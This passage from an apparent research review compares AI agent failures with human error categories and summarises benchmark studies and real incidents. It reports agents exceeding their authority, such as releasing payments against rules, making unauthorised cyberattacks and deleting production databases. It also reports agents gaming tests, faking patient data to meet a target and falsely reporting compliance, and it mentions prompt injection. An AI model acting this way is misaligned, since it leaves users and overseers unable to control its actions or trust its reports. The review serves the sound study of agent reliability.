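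Situational violations happen when people can't do the job within the rules. British Rail forbade shunters, who coupled wagons, from standing between wagons while an engine was pushing them. But some couplings were too short to connect except when the wagons met and compressed their buffers. Shunters stood between the wagons anyway, and some died there every year. Exceptional violations occur in rare or new situations. Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline, one of whom collapses from poisonous gas in the inspection pit. The other knows from training to stay out and radio for help, but jumps in after him.

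Reason gives some evidence that violations are a different kind of failure from errors. Error rates hardly vary with age or sex, but the people most likely to break rules are young men with a high opinion of their own skills. People who break a rule have often weighed an immediate benefit, such as meeting a deadline, against a remote chance of an accident. A checklist does little to change that calculation, because they already remember the rule.

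Punishment may not change rule-breaking much either. In a 1996 study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, four factors, including how well the work was planned and whether the operators saw a better way to do it, explained 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. Supervision and punishment on their own explained only 20 per cent, and adding them to the four factors raised the total to 67 per cent.

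Someone can also break a rule knowingly but be wrong about the consequences. Reason calls this a mistaken circumvention. He puts most of the Chernobyl operators' final actions in this class, because they shut down safety systems apparently without understanding the reactor's physics.

### What would count as a violation by an agent

Neither of the two main trace taxonomies has a class for violations. MAST's label for disobeying the task specification and Barke and colleagues' adherence class both cover forgetting, misreading and deliberate rule-breaking. The adherence class includes "ignoring directives", which sounds deliberate, but annotators can assign it without evidence that the agent knew the rule or meant to break it. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which uses MAST's modes as a checklist, moves MAST's label from system design to agent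 execution, but the new heading doesn't depend on what the agent knew either.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives the same kind of behaviour a more pointed name. In its example, an agent does simple arithmetic itself although its prompt requires it to use a calculator tool. The agent may be treating the tool as unnecessary, which would make this a routine violation like the short cut across the park. But it may have lost track of the instruction or taken it as advice. Developers have no clear way to mark which instructions are binding, and the paper recommends separating mandatory rules from optional guidance.

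To show that an agent tends to commit violations, an experiment should meet four conditions:

1. The rule was in the context when the agent acted.
2. The model can state the rule and apply it to the case.
3. Breaking the rule served some goal, such as finishing the task or saving money.
4. Changing the incentive changes how often the agent breaks the rule, while the rule itself stays the same.

An agent that has lost track of a rule should break it about as often whether the fine is $100 or $10,000. Varying the fine is an imperfect test, since extra text about a fine could also distract the agent or remind it of the rule. The test also works only by comparing rates over many runs, so the label for a single run still depends on whether the agent acknowledged the rule.

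*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) illustrates why frequent rule-breaking is not enough to show that an agent is committing violations. Two small Qwen models had to leave locked files alone while some files changed between locked and unlocked. When the models acted without reasoning first, they moved locked files more and more often as the run went on. They even moved locked files whose status had never changed, in 12.8 per cent of attempts by one model and 10.1 per cent by the other. When the models reasoned first, the rates stayed low. These failures look more like lapses than violations, because reasoning could well help a model keep track of locks, but it is less clear why it would remove a motive for ignoring them.

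### Rules that block the task

The experiment in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It tested 12 open-weight models on office work in seven invented organisations, including a payments company and a university. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still needed a second signature. Nobody with the authority to approve an exception was available, so the agent could comply only by doing part of the work, stopping and reporting back. Every scenario therefore created the conditions for a situational violation.

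The rule appeared either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's own request. Lee and colleagues ran each task with and without pressure to persist. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the work through and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. Software then checked whether the agent had changed the item that the rule protected. These are the average violation rates:

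| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to persist | With pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Violation rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to persist, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent.

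Ignorance of the rules explains very few of these violations. In 98.3 per cent of the 1,016 violations in that condition, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. An LLM judge examined 98 of the violations, all from tasks on which the same model had complied without the pressure. In 87 of the 98, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Across the judged violations of both kinds of rule, agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason (83 per cent).

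In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It stopped twice and, after the second reminder, noted that an emergency option was only for payments the bank had returned. It used the option anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user had stated the same rule, the model kept to it through six reminders. The first run is best described as a violation, because the model correctly stated the limit and then acted against it.

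The evidence on incentives is less clear. An instruction to persist offers the agent no reward and is just another instruction competing with the rule. Agents rarely thought the user had lifted the rule. In the 91 judged violations that involved a reminder, they read it as permission only 4 times. But they broke rules in documents far more often than rules in the user's request. They may have assumed that a request outranks a document, as a new employee might wrongly think a manager's request overrides the staff handbook.

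### Fines and performance targets

Fines test incentives more directly. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing chatbot. In the strictest version, the prompt stated that the law required certified vendors for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the law cost an extra $2,400. Some prompts added that breaking the law carried a $2,400 fine but that an audit was unlikely.

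If an "unlikely" audit has a one-in-five chance of happening, the expected fine is 0.2 × $2,400 = $480. A buyer who cared only about money would therefore break the law, but would comply if the fine were $7,200 and an audit were likely.

Some models behaved like this buyer. With no fine mentioned, ten of the 12 models chose a certified vendor every time they named a vendor. The small fine cut compliance from 100 per cent to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, while five other models stayed at 100 per cent. With the large fine, Gemini returned to 100 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of day-care centres by Gneezy and Rustichini. Parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

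The command stayed the same, so forgetting probably doesn't explain Gemini's changes. But the model may have inferred from the small fine that the law let it choose between complying and paying. That would be a mistake about what the law required, and the experiment does not rule it out.

Other results from the study are harder to interpret. Of 6,743 noncompliant answers, 96 per cent mentioned the regulation. But some prompts described the regulation without giving any command, or even said that using certified vendors was not mandatory, so many of these answers may not be violations. Deadlines seemed to have a strong effect. When the prompt used neutral wording, mentioned a small fine and made the request urgent, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. But Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash complied only about 10 per cent of the time even without the deadline. The chatbots also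 only recommended a vendor and did not make the purchase.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents performance targets that conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 suggested that the other 25 patients' test results "might be data entry errors" and replaced them with values that met the trial's criteria. Across the 12 models, violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20.

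Li and colleagues later had the models judge their own runs. The 11 models that had committed violations each recognised between 61 and 96 per cent of them as unethical, so they could evidently apply the standard when asked. But the question draws attention to the ethical problem, as the isolated questions about airline policy did, so the answers don't show that the models recognised the problem while they were working. If MiniMax-M2.7 really believed the test results were typing errors, replacing them was a mistake rather than a violation, however poor its evidence.

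Each scenario in the study had one version that demanded the target and another that only described the benefits of meeting it. Among the 473 pairs of runs with both results, agents committed violations in 34 per cent of runs that demanded the target and 29 per cent of runs that only described the benefits. Because every version included a target, the comparison can't show how much the target itself contributed, so the study provides less evidence about incentives than its design suggests.

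### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers often judge an agent's code by running automated tests, so an agent can appear to succeed by exploiting the tests. The study by Baker and colleagues that Ezell and colleagues cite found that OpenAI models wrote about cheating before they did it. One agent, for example, planned in its written reasoning to skip the tests. The plan shows that the cheating was not a slip, but calling it a violation also requires knowing what rules the agent had received.

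*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might require a prime-checking function to reject 7. A correct program must fail such a test, so any pass means that the agent exploited the test.

GPT-5 did so in 92 per cent of one set of short programming tasks under the loosest prompt, which told models to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, although doing both was impossible. When the prompt told models to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85 to 33 per cent. Unclear priorities seem to have caused much of the behaviour on these tasks, at least for GPT-5.

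Clearer instructions were less effective on larger software repairs, where replacing a looser prompt with a strict one reduced the share of tasks in which GPT-5 exploited the tests from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving it a formal way to hand a faulty task to a person reduced the rate further, to 9 per cent, but this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The result fits Reason's view that people are less likely to break rules when the rules leave them a workable way to do the job.

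*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could either take a short cut or do the task honestly, whereas agents in *ImpossibleBench* had no honest way to pass. Seven agents built programs to predict values in tables of data. In one task, records from the same source, such as one person or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well by looking up the source's earlier values, but this method would fail on any new source. LLM judges found that agents had exploited such short cuts in 57.1 per cent of runs.

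An explicit rule against these methods reduced the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while four models showed no significant change. Forgetting or not knowing the rule therefore explains little of the behaviour, because stating the rule should have reduced the rate more.

An agent can recognise a short cut without thinking it wrong. A further judge found signs that agents had recognised the short cut in at least 88 per cent of the exploitative runs for six of the seven agents. But DeepSeek V4 Pro explicitly questioned the method in only 1 per cent of its runs, and more often described it as a successful strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35 per cent. An agent that doubts a forbidden method and submits it anyway is much closer to a violation than one that considers the method legitimate.

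Added pressure had no visible effect in a small pilot that Prasad and colleagues ran on different tasks. They told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results and gave some agents unattainable targets, but saw no clear cheating.

### Unauthorised actions by recent models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation.

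Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, and that Jain said the two were hard to balance. Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told agents to persist. None of this shows whether Astra knew it was exceeding its authority or misjudged how far that authority went.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. Its reasons included that the action was harmless and that nobody had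 explicitly forbidden it.

Those two reasons fit different categories of human failure. An agent that calls a forbidden action harmless accepts that the rule applies and overrides it, which is a violation. If it is wrong about the harm, its action fits Reason's category of mistaken circumvention well. An agent that believes nobody has forbidden the action has made a mistake about the rule. That excuse is hard to accept in the tests where the instructions prohibited anything not listed.

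The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rates don't show how often users would have seen such behaviour. It also noted that awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced the model. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may see no reason to follow rules meant to protect real systems.

### Learned disposition or badly resolved conflict

One explanation for these results is that training gives some models a lasting tendency to put success above rules. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, linked reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to a rise in the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. If training rewards a result no matter how the model gets it, one would expect the model to learn short cuts. The large differences between models on the same tasks also fit this explanation.

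False reports give some further support to the view that agents knowingly break rules. In the sample that Lee and colleagues' judge examined, agents falsely reported compliance after 60 of 178 violations and disclosed the violation after 67. An agent that thought its action was allowed would have had less reason to misreport it. But a false report can also be an ordinary error. The sample also deliberately included similar numbers of runs from most models, so these counts don't give a general rate.

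The other explanation is that the models try to follow all their instructions but rank them badly. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training teaches models both to obey the law and to help the user, and that a deadline or a manager's request can lead them to put helping the user first. This would be a rule-based mistake, in which a usually good rule ("do what the user asks") displaces one that should take priority. This explanation fits GPT-5's response to clearer instructions and the lower violation rates when the user stated the rule. Thaman found written reasons in 72 per cent of exploits, and these often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Both a model that had misunderstood its priorities and one making excuses would write such reasons.

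Both explanations probably apply, to different models and tasks. Gemma's handling of the research grant is strong evidence of a violation. But when an agent only mentions a rule and then follows another instruction, a mistake about priorities is at least as plausible as a violation.

An experiment could separate the two by giving a model one of Lee and colleagues' tasks in a fresh context and asking only whether the rule or the request takes priority. If the model chooses the request, it has the priorities wrong, and stating the right order in the prompt should solve most of the problem. If it chooses the rule but keeps breaking it during the task, even when the prompt states the right order, a mistake about priorities is probably not the cause.

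The experimenter could then vary the incentive by changing one number, such as the amount the company would save if the agent finished the job. More violations at $100,000 than at $100 would suggest that the agent was weighing the rule against the benefit. The experimenter could also tell some agents that an auditor would review their work. An agent that sincerely thought the request took priority would have little reason to behave differently. But mentioning an auditor might also remind agents of the rule, so a third group should be reminded of the rule without being told about an audit.

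## Failures recorded in deployed agents

Nearly all the traces described so far come from tasks that researchers set. Failures in real use appear in public databases, which collect incidents disclosed by victims, journalists or security researchers, and in a few studies that sample logs of ordinary work. Only the sampled logs can show roughly how often agents fail.

### 695 public incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the largest study of public incidents, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched two repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the reports behind each one and dropped 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 with no actual failure or harm, and 68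 in which the harm did not arise between an agent and the people around it.

The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, and 23 of the 280 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones. All 23 fit the existing classes.

They define an agent broadly enough to include chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person takes part in each action, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system acts by itself for a while. The systems in the high-autonomy group are more like the agents in the trace studies. The table shows the published counts as shares of each group, and one incident can have several labels.

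| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 38% | 38% |
| Unclear provenance: users can't tell where information comes from | 224 | 41% | 17% |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 25% | 16% |
| Unclear agent role: users don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 14% | 10% |
| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause or constrain the agent | 81 | 10% | 15% |
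| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 9% | 5% |
| Unhealthy dependency on the agent | 54 | 11% | 2% |
| Delegated authority spreads to other activities | 44 | 4% | 12% |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 6% | 7% |
| No effective repair | 42 | 5% | 8% |
| Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 4% | 8% |

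All 12 modes occur at both levels, and the researchers conclude that autonomy mainly changes the form a failure takes. A student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems went beyond the request, but the student could discard the picture, while Operator had already charged the eggs to the journalist's card.

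The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. The incidents span ten years, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the columns also compare older products with newer ones. The researchers also argue that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. This is plausible, but no two incidents involve the same model and task in different deployments.

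Two coders agreed well on the modes (kappa 0.74 to 0.93), but few of the modes describe an error by the agent. "No timely intervention", for example, describes the user's chances of stopping any kind of failure. Even a boundary violation could be a lapse, a mistake or a violation in Reason's sense. Operator may have misread "find" as "buy", or lost the original wording during the task, and a newspaper report isn't enough to tell which.

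### Recording the mechanism

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to collect more of the missing detail. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates to leave 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. Each record needs a source, a word-for-word quotation from it, and entries for three groups of mechanism fields:

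- **System:** the part of the system involved, the agent's autonomy and capabilities, the target and the vendor.
- **Course of events:** what set the event off, whether the agent itself acted, and the consequences.
- **Response:** any guardrails, whether something bypassed them, and what anyone did to fix the problem.

Curators often had to enter "unknown". In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources don't describe how the guardrails performed, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in every case. These fields cover much of what Ezell and colleagues call system and contextual factors. None of them records the agent's plan, the contents of its context or a test of its knowledge, so even a complete record would leave most of the five questions unanswered.

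The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. Of its 487 records, 285 are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved harm to a real party. Another 92 are failures with no attacker, which are the closest to human error, and 87 of them caused harm. InjecAgent, a security benchmark, doesn't test for failures without an attacker, because an attacker's instruction triggers all 1,054 of its cases.

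Most of the apparent rise in harm with autonomy disappears when each level of autonomy has the same mix of sources. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, the share of records with real harm rises from 8 per cent for assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference, using the whole registry, the shares from least to most autonomous were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, though some of these figures rest on very few records.

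### Why incident counts are not rates

Suppose agents make 10,000 lapses and 10,000 mistakes in a year, and journalists report every one that destroys somebody's data. If one lapse in 1,000 and one mistake in 100 do so, the public record will contain 10 lapses and 100 mistakes, even though the two were equally common. Nobody knows the real rates at which lapses and mistakes destroy data, so the record cannot be corrected for the difference.

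Novelty probably has a similar effect, since journalists are more likely to report the first deleted database than the fiftieth. The counts also depend on what each source chooses to publish. A single security research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records of generative agents acting, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using their counts to estimate risk or rank vendors. Aviation has had the same problem for decades. NASA says that the reports pilots and controllers voluntarily submit to its reporting system can't show how often events occur.

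Public incidents also rarely come with a trace, and an agent's later explanation is a poor substitute. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder then asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had broken its own rules, which sounds like a violation, and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, which sounds like a mistake. The agent wrote both statements after the founder had confronted it with the damage, so neither is good evidence of what it was trying to do beforehand.

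### The deletion of a course platform

A better-documented case is that of Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported it for Fortune in March 2026. Grigorev had already published a post-mortem in his newsletter, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and he later described the events again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

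Grigorev managed his servers on Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. He wanted to add a second website to the same setup. Claude Code, his coding agent, advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With no list of existing resources, Terraform began creating everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

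The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes every resource listed in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the resources, so Terraform should remove them. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the automatic backups and the platform, including two and a half years of coursework. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored it about 24 hours later.

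| Question | Evidence in the three accounts | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent err? | Yes, it deleted far more than the duplicates | The exact commands |
| Did the action match the plan? | Yes, it announced the destroy command and ran it | Whether it had planned to replace the state file |
| Was the instruction still in the context? | Grigorev had asked for only the duplicates to go | The prompt at that step |
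| Can the model apply the instruction when asked about it alone? | None | Repeated tests with the old state file and the instruction |
| Did the agent acknowledge that the instruction ruled this out? | No account mentions it | The full written reasoning |

The best guess is that the final command, destroy, was a rule-based mistake. A slip is unlikely, and nothing published points to a violation. Removing resources with the program that created them is a good rule, and it would have worked if the state file had listed only the duplicates. But if the agent's context no longer included the replacement of that file, the failure was a lapse. The critical failure was probably the earlier replacement of the state file, because the run never recovered from it. The accounts contain the least detail about that step.

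Fortune's summary attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop and doesn't mention the replaced file. Anyone who classified the incident from that summary would place the decisive error an hour too early and assign it to the wrong party.

Grigorev's own two accounts also differ in ways that a log could resolve. In the post-mortem, the agent writes that it "cannot do it" and will use the destroy command, as if it were working around something that had blocked the first method. In the interview, the command is a shortcut that Grigorev approved, after the agent called deleting things one by one boring and asked whether to run it. He mentions only in the interview that he had explicitly told the agent not to touch the live system, and that he was running it with permission checks off.

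Grigorev acknowledges that much of the failure was his. He ignored the advice to separate the projects, handed over the archive before checking that the clean-up had finished, and let the destroy command run. He did not know that deleting the database would also delete its backups, which is a knowledge-based mistake. The missing state file is hard to classify even from his own account, because he writes both that he forgot it, which would be a lapse, and that he had assumed it was stored online, which would be a mistake.

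The person and the agent accepted the same bad argument, so neither was much of a check on the other. In HFACS terms, the switched-off permission checks and the shared setup were preconditions that let one wrong command affect everything. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, moved backups out of Terraform's reach and started running such commands himself. These measures would help whatever kind of error the agent made.

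### Ordinary sessions compared with benchmarks

Records of everyday programming can be compared more fairly with benchmark traces. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) sampled about 42,800 runs of an internal coding agent at Meta over five weeks. They defined classes of failure from runs that users had disliked, then used a language model to look for those failures in the sample. The model flagged 29.2 per cent of runs. The researchers required at least 80 per cent of each classifier's flags to be correct, so the true figure could be noticeably lower. It could also be higher if the model missed many failures.

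*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. It counts a failure only when the developer objected to something, and reports 16,118 such episodes. Nine out of ten wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust without doing lasting damage, unlike the failures that reach the newspapers.

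The table compares both studies with the 170 failed runs in the Microsoft collection. The columns have different bases, so only large differences mean much.

| Failure | Meta, share of all runs | Tang and colleagues, share of objections | Microsoft, share of critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instruction or constraint | 16.0% | 38.3% | 24.1% |
| Unrequested action | 6.6% | 10.2% | No separate class |
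| Misread request | No separate class | 27.0% | 7.6% |
| Faulty tool call | 14.0% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| False report of the agent's own work | No separate class | 22.6% | No separate class |

Benchmarks and field records agree most closely on ignored instructions, which rank first or second in each column. Tang and colleagues call these "constraint violations", a label that applies whether or not the agent knew it was breaking a rule. They attribute 74 per cent of them to a failure to follow instructions, which nearly restates the problem. Their explanation for another 5 per cent is more informative. In these cases the agent followed its usual behaviour instead of an explicit request, as when it added error checks to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. This resembles the many human slips caused by strong habits, or the mistake of applying a good rule in the wrong situation.

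One result from Nanda and colleagues hints that ignorance is not the main cause. A second model monitored the runs and sent the agent a reminder when it drifted from its instructions. In runs with a single reminder, 88 per cent of the agents that had drifted stopped doing so. This figure is inflated because it excludes runs that needed several reminders, but an agent that corrects itself after a reminder was presumably able to follow the instruction all along.

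Misread requests are much more common among developers' objections than in the Microsoft runs. Benchmark tasks usually specify the desired result, whereas developers often work out what they want as they go. In 44 per cent of the misread requests, the developer had left out something important. One agent, for instance, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. Including the Microsoft class for under-specified requests would raise the Microsoft column to 20 per cent and remove most of the difference.

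The clearest disagreement is over tool calls. Nanda and colleagues count a run only if the agent repeatedly makes bad calls or ignores their failure, yet they still find this in one run in seven. Meta's agents use in-house tools that a model is unlikely to have seen in training, so many of these failures may be knowledge-based mistakes. The tool-call failure rate was about 11 per cent for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus ignored instructions less often (13 against 19 per cent). Developers may never notice a bad call if the agent eventually finds another way to do the task.

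The reported frequency of loops also differs. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a benchmark study of lightweight coding agents, attributes 35.1 per cent of 1,100 failed runs to loops without progress or exhausted budgets. Meta's classifier found loops in 5.2 per cent of all runs, or 18 per cent of the flagged ones. A developer can interrupt a looping agent, while a benchmark lets it run until the budget is exhausted.

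False premises were the most common root cause in the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, but they are harder to find in field data. Developers object to what they can see, such as broken code or a false claim that the tests pass, and the wrong assumption that led to the problem may have come many steps earlier. The findings may therefore differ because of what each study could observe.

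### Mistakes per 1,000 steps

Unlike these studies, *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) counts errors per step. It describes a system for monitoring agents at work, but its published rates come from a benchmark in which four agents had to decide which of 2,737 warnings from code security scanners were real. All four used the same scaffold, with tools for reading and searching files and a limit of 20 steps. They produced 10,515 runs, totaling 87,140 steps.

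A model that gives probabilities as answers to fixed questions scored 11,760 of the steps for local mistakes. The system then sorted the 594 most suspicious steps into categories.

| Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool arguments, such as a path that doesn't exist | 8.7 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Making the same call again although it had failed or already returned an answer | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
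| Treating a search that failed or found nothing as evidence | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Wasted effort, such as overly general searches | 16.8 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

These rates are lower bounds, because the other 95 per cent of the scored steps were not categorised. The smaller rates are also based on few cases. If the sample was split evenly among the models, 3.1 per 1,000 is about nine steps and 5.6 is about sixteen, so the order of the models in that row could easily change.

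The rates help explain why tool errors look so different across studies. The average run had about eight steps, so 12 wrong arguments per 1,000 steps is about one per ten runs. Few of these errors are likely to be critical failures.

The second row combines failed calls with calls that had already worked, so it does not measure failed calls alone. Dar separately reports that the agents almost never retried an identical call immediately after a failure. Gumaan found a strong tendency to repeat failed calls in very small models, but this tendency may therefore be much weaker in larger ones.

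Drawing a conclusion from an empty lookup is probably a rule-based mistake. One agent searched for security patterns, found none, and concluded that the code lacked a safety check. Sometimes, though, an empty result is evidence. After a failed lookup, three of the four agents mislabelled fewer harmless warnings as dangerous and were no worse at recognising real flaws.

Such local errors seem to explain few of the wrong verdicts. When two models disagreed about a warning, their investigations were nearly as similar as when they agreed. The models mostly went wrong in judging the evidence, as did the research agents that settled on an answer too early.

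Dar also gives five anecdotes from real use, and one shows how someone labeling a failure can blame the wrong party. Agents in many runs reported that a search found nothing. The search tool had a fault that made it return "no matches" for valid patterns, so the agents had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false result. Many of them worked around the problem and finished their tasks, and someone noticed the fault only after grouping the failed searches from all the runs.

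## Agent failures with no human counterpart, and human errors with no agent counterpart

Some agent failures fit none of Reason's classes well, such as making up the result of a tool call. Three questions help decide whether a failure like this has a human counterpart:

1. Does it look like something people do?
2. Does it have the same cause?
3. Does the remedy that works on people also work on agents?

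The appearance of a failure is weak evidence of whether it has a counterpart, because very different causes can put the same wrong figure on an invoice. A class of failure lacks a counterpart if both its cause and the remedy it needs are different. If only the cause differs, a manager can still treat the failure much like the human error.

"Cause" here means what an accident investigator would write down. If an instruction was unavailable when it was needed, the cause is the same whether a nurse forgot it or an agent's scaffold deleted it. Brains and language models work so differently that, under a stricter definition, no agent failure would have the same cause as a human error.

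### Failures that are nobody's error

A comparison of agent and human errors has to leave out some failures, such as the false search results in Dar's anecdote and the outages behind 8 of the 170 failed Microsoft runs. An investigator would normally record both as equipment faults. Counting outages as agent errors would create a class with no human counterpart only because agent and human errors were counted by different rules. It would also reduce every other class's share of the total.

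Faulty tests distort the comparison too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on τ-bench and on the general-assistant questions in GAIA. Other researchers had already found faults, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If an agent confidently solves one of these tasks, the benchmark records it as wrong and overconfident. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better. Part of their apparent overconfidence therefore came from faults in the benchmark.

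When Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent, most models did nearly as well as they did without the faults. Agents seem to cope with temporary faults, so some outages that end a run may be impossible for any agent to work around.

### Five candidates

| Agent failure | Nearest human relative | Same cause? | Same remedy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool results | Confabulation | Unclear | Partly | Partial counterpart, weak evidence |
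| Lost conversation | Forgetting | Broadly | Yes | Counterpart, fairly strong evidence |
| Endless repetition | Losing one's place, perseveration | Probably not | Probably not | Probably no counterpart, weak to moderate evidence |
| Obeying instructions in data | Being conned | No for bare commands, partly for false stories | Largely | Partial counterpart, moderate evidence |
| Same error in many copies | Colleagues with the same training | Only loosely | No | No close counterpart, moderate evidence |

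In neurology, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with a false account that the patient believes. The agents that could not read scanned bills did something that looks similar when they entered made-up amounts in a spreadsheet. Invented information was the critical failure in 17 of the 170 Microsoft runs, but that class also includes errors such as invented file paths, so invented tool results alone are probably rarer.

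Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* suggests that this happens because developers have designed models to give an answer instead of admitting ignorance, whereas a restaurant worker who is unsure can ask the boss. If that is right, the agent resembles an employee whose firm never rewards "I don't know" more than it resembles a patient with brain damage. Whatever the cause, a program should be able to catch an agent's false figures by comparing them with the tool results in its log, just as an auditor can catch a dishonest bookkeeper by comparing every figure with a receipt.

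Lost conversations, which made up 2.8 per cent of the labels in MAST, are closer to ordinary forgetting. The main difference is that people seldom forget an intention completely. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes several degrees of forgetting, including a vague feeling that one should be doing something and staring into an open refrigerator without knowing why. That unease can prompt a person to stop and think. An agent whose scaffold has deleted a message may have nothing in its context to suggest that anything is missing.

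The remedy is much the same, though. People use lists, calendars and sticky notes, and agents can keep notes too. In the puzzle games described earlier, GPT-6 Astra far less often abandoned rules it had worked out when an adapter preserved more of its earlier reasoning.

A user can make a model forget its mistakes by clearing its context, which no manager can do with an employee. Schneier on Security reports that the AI expert Simon Willison does this when a model is on the wrong track, because correcting it is harder. The experiments on retries suggest that clearing the context doesn't always help.

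### Repetition without end

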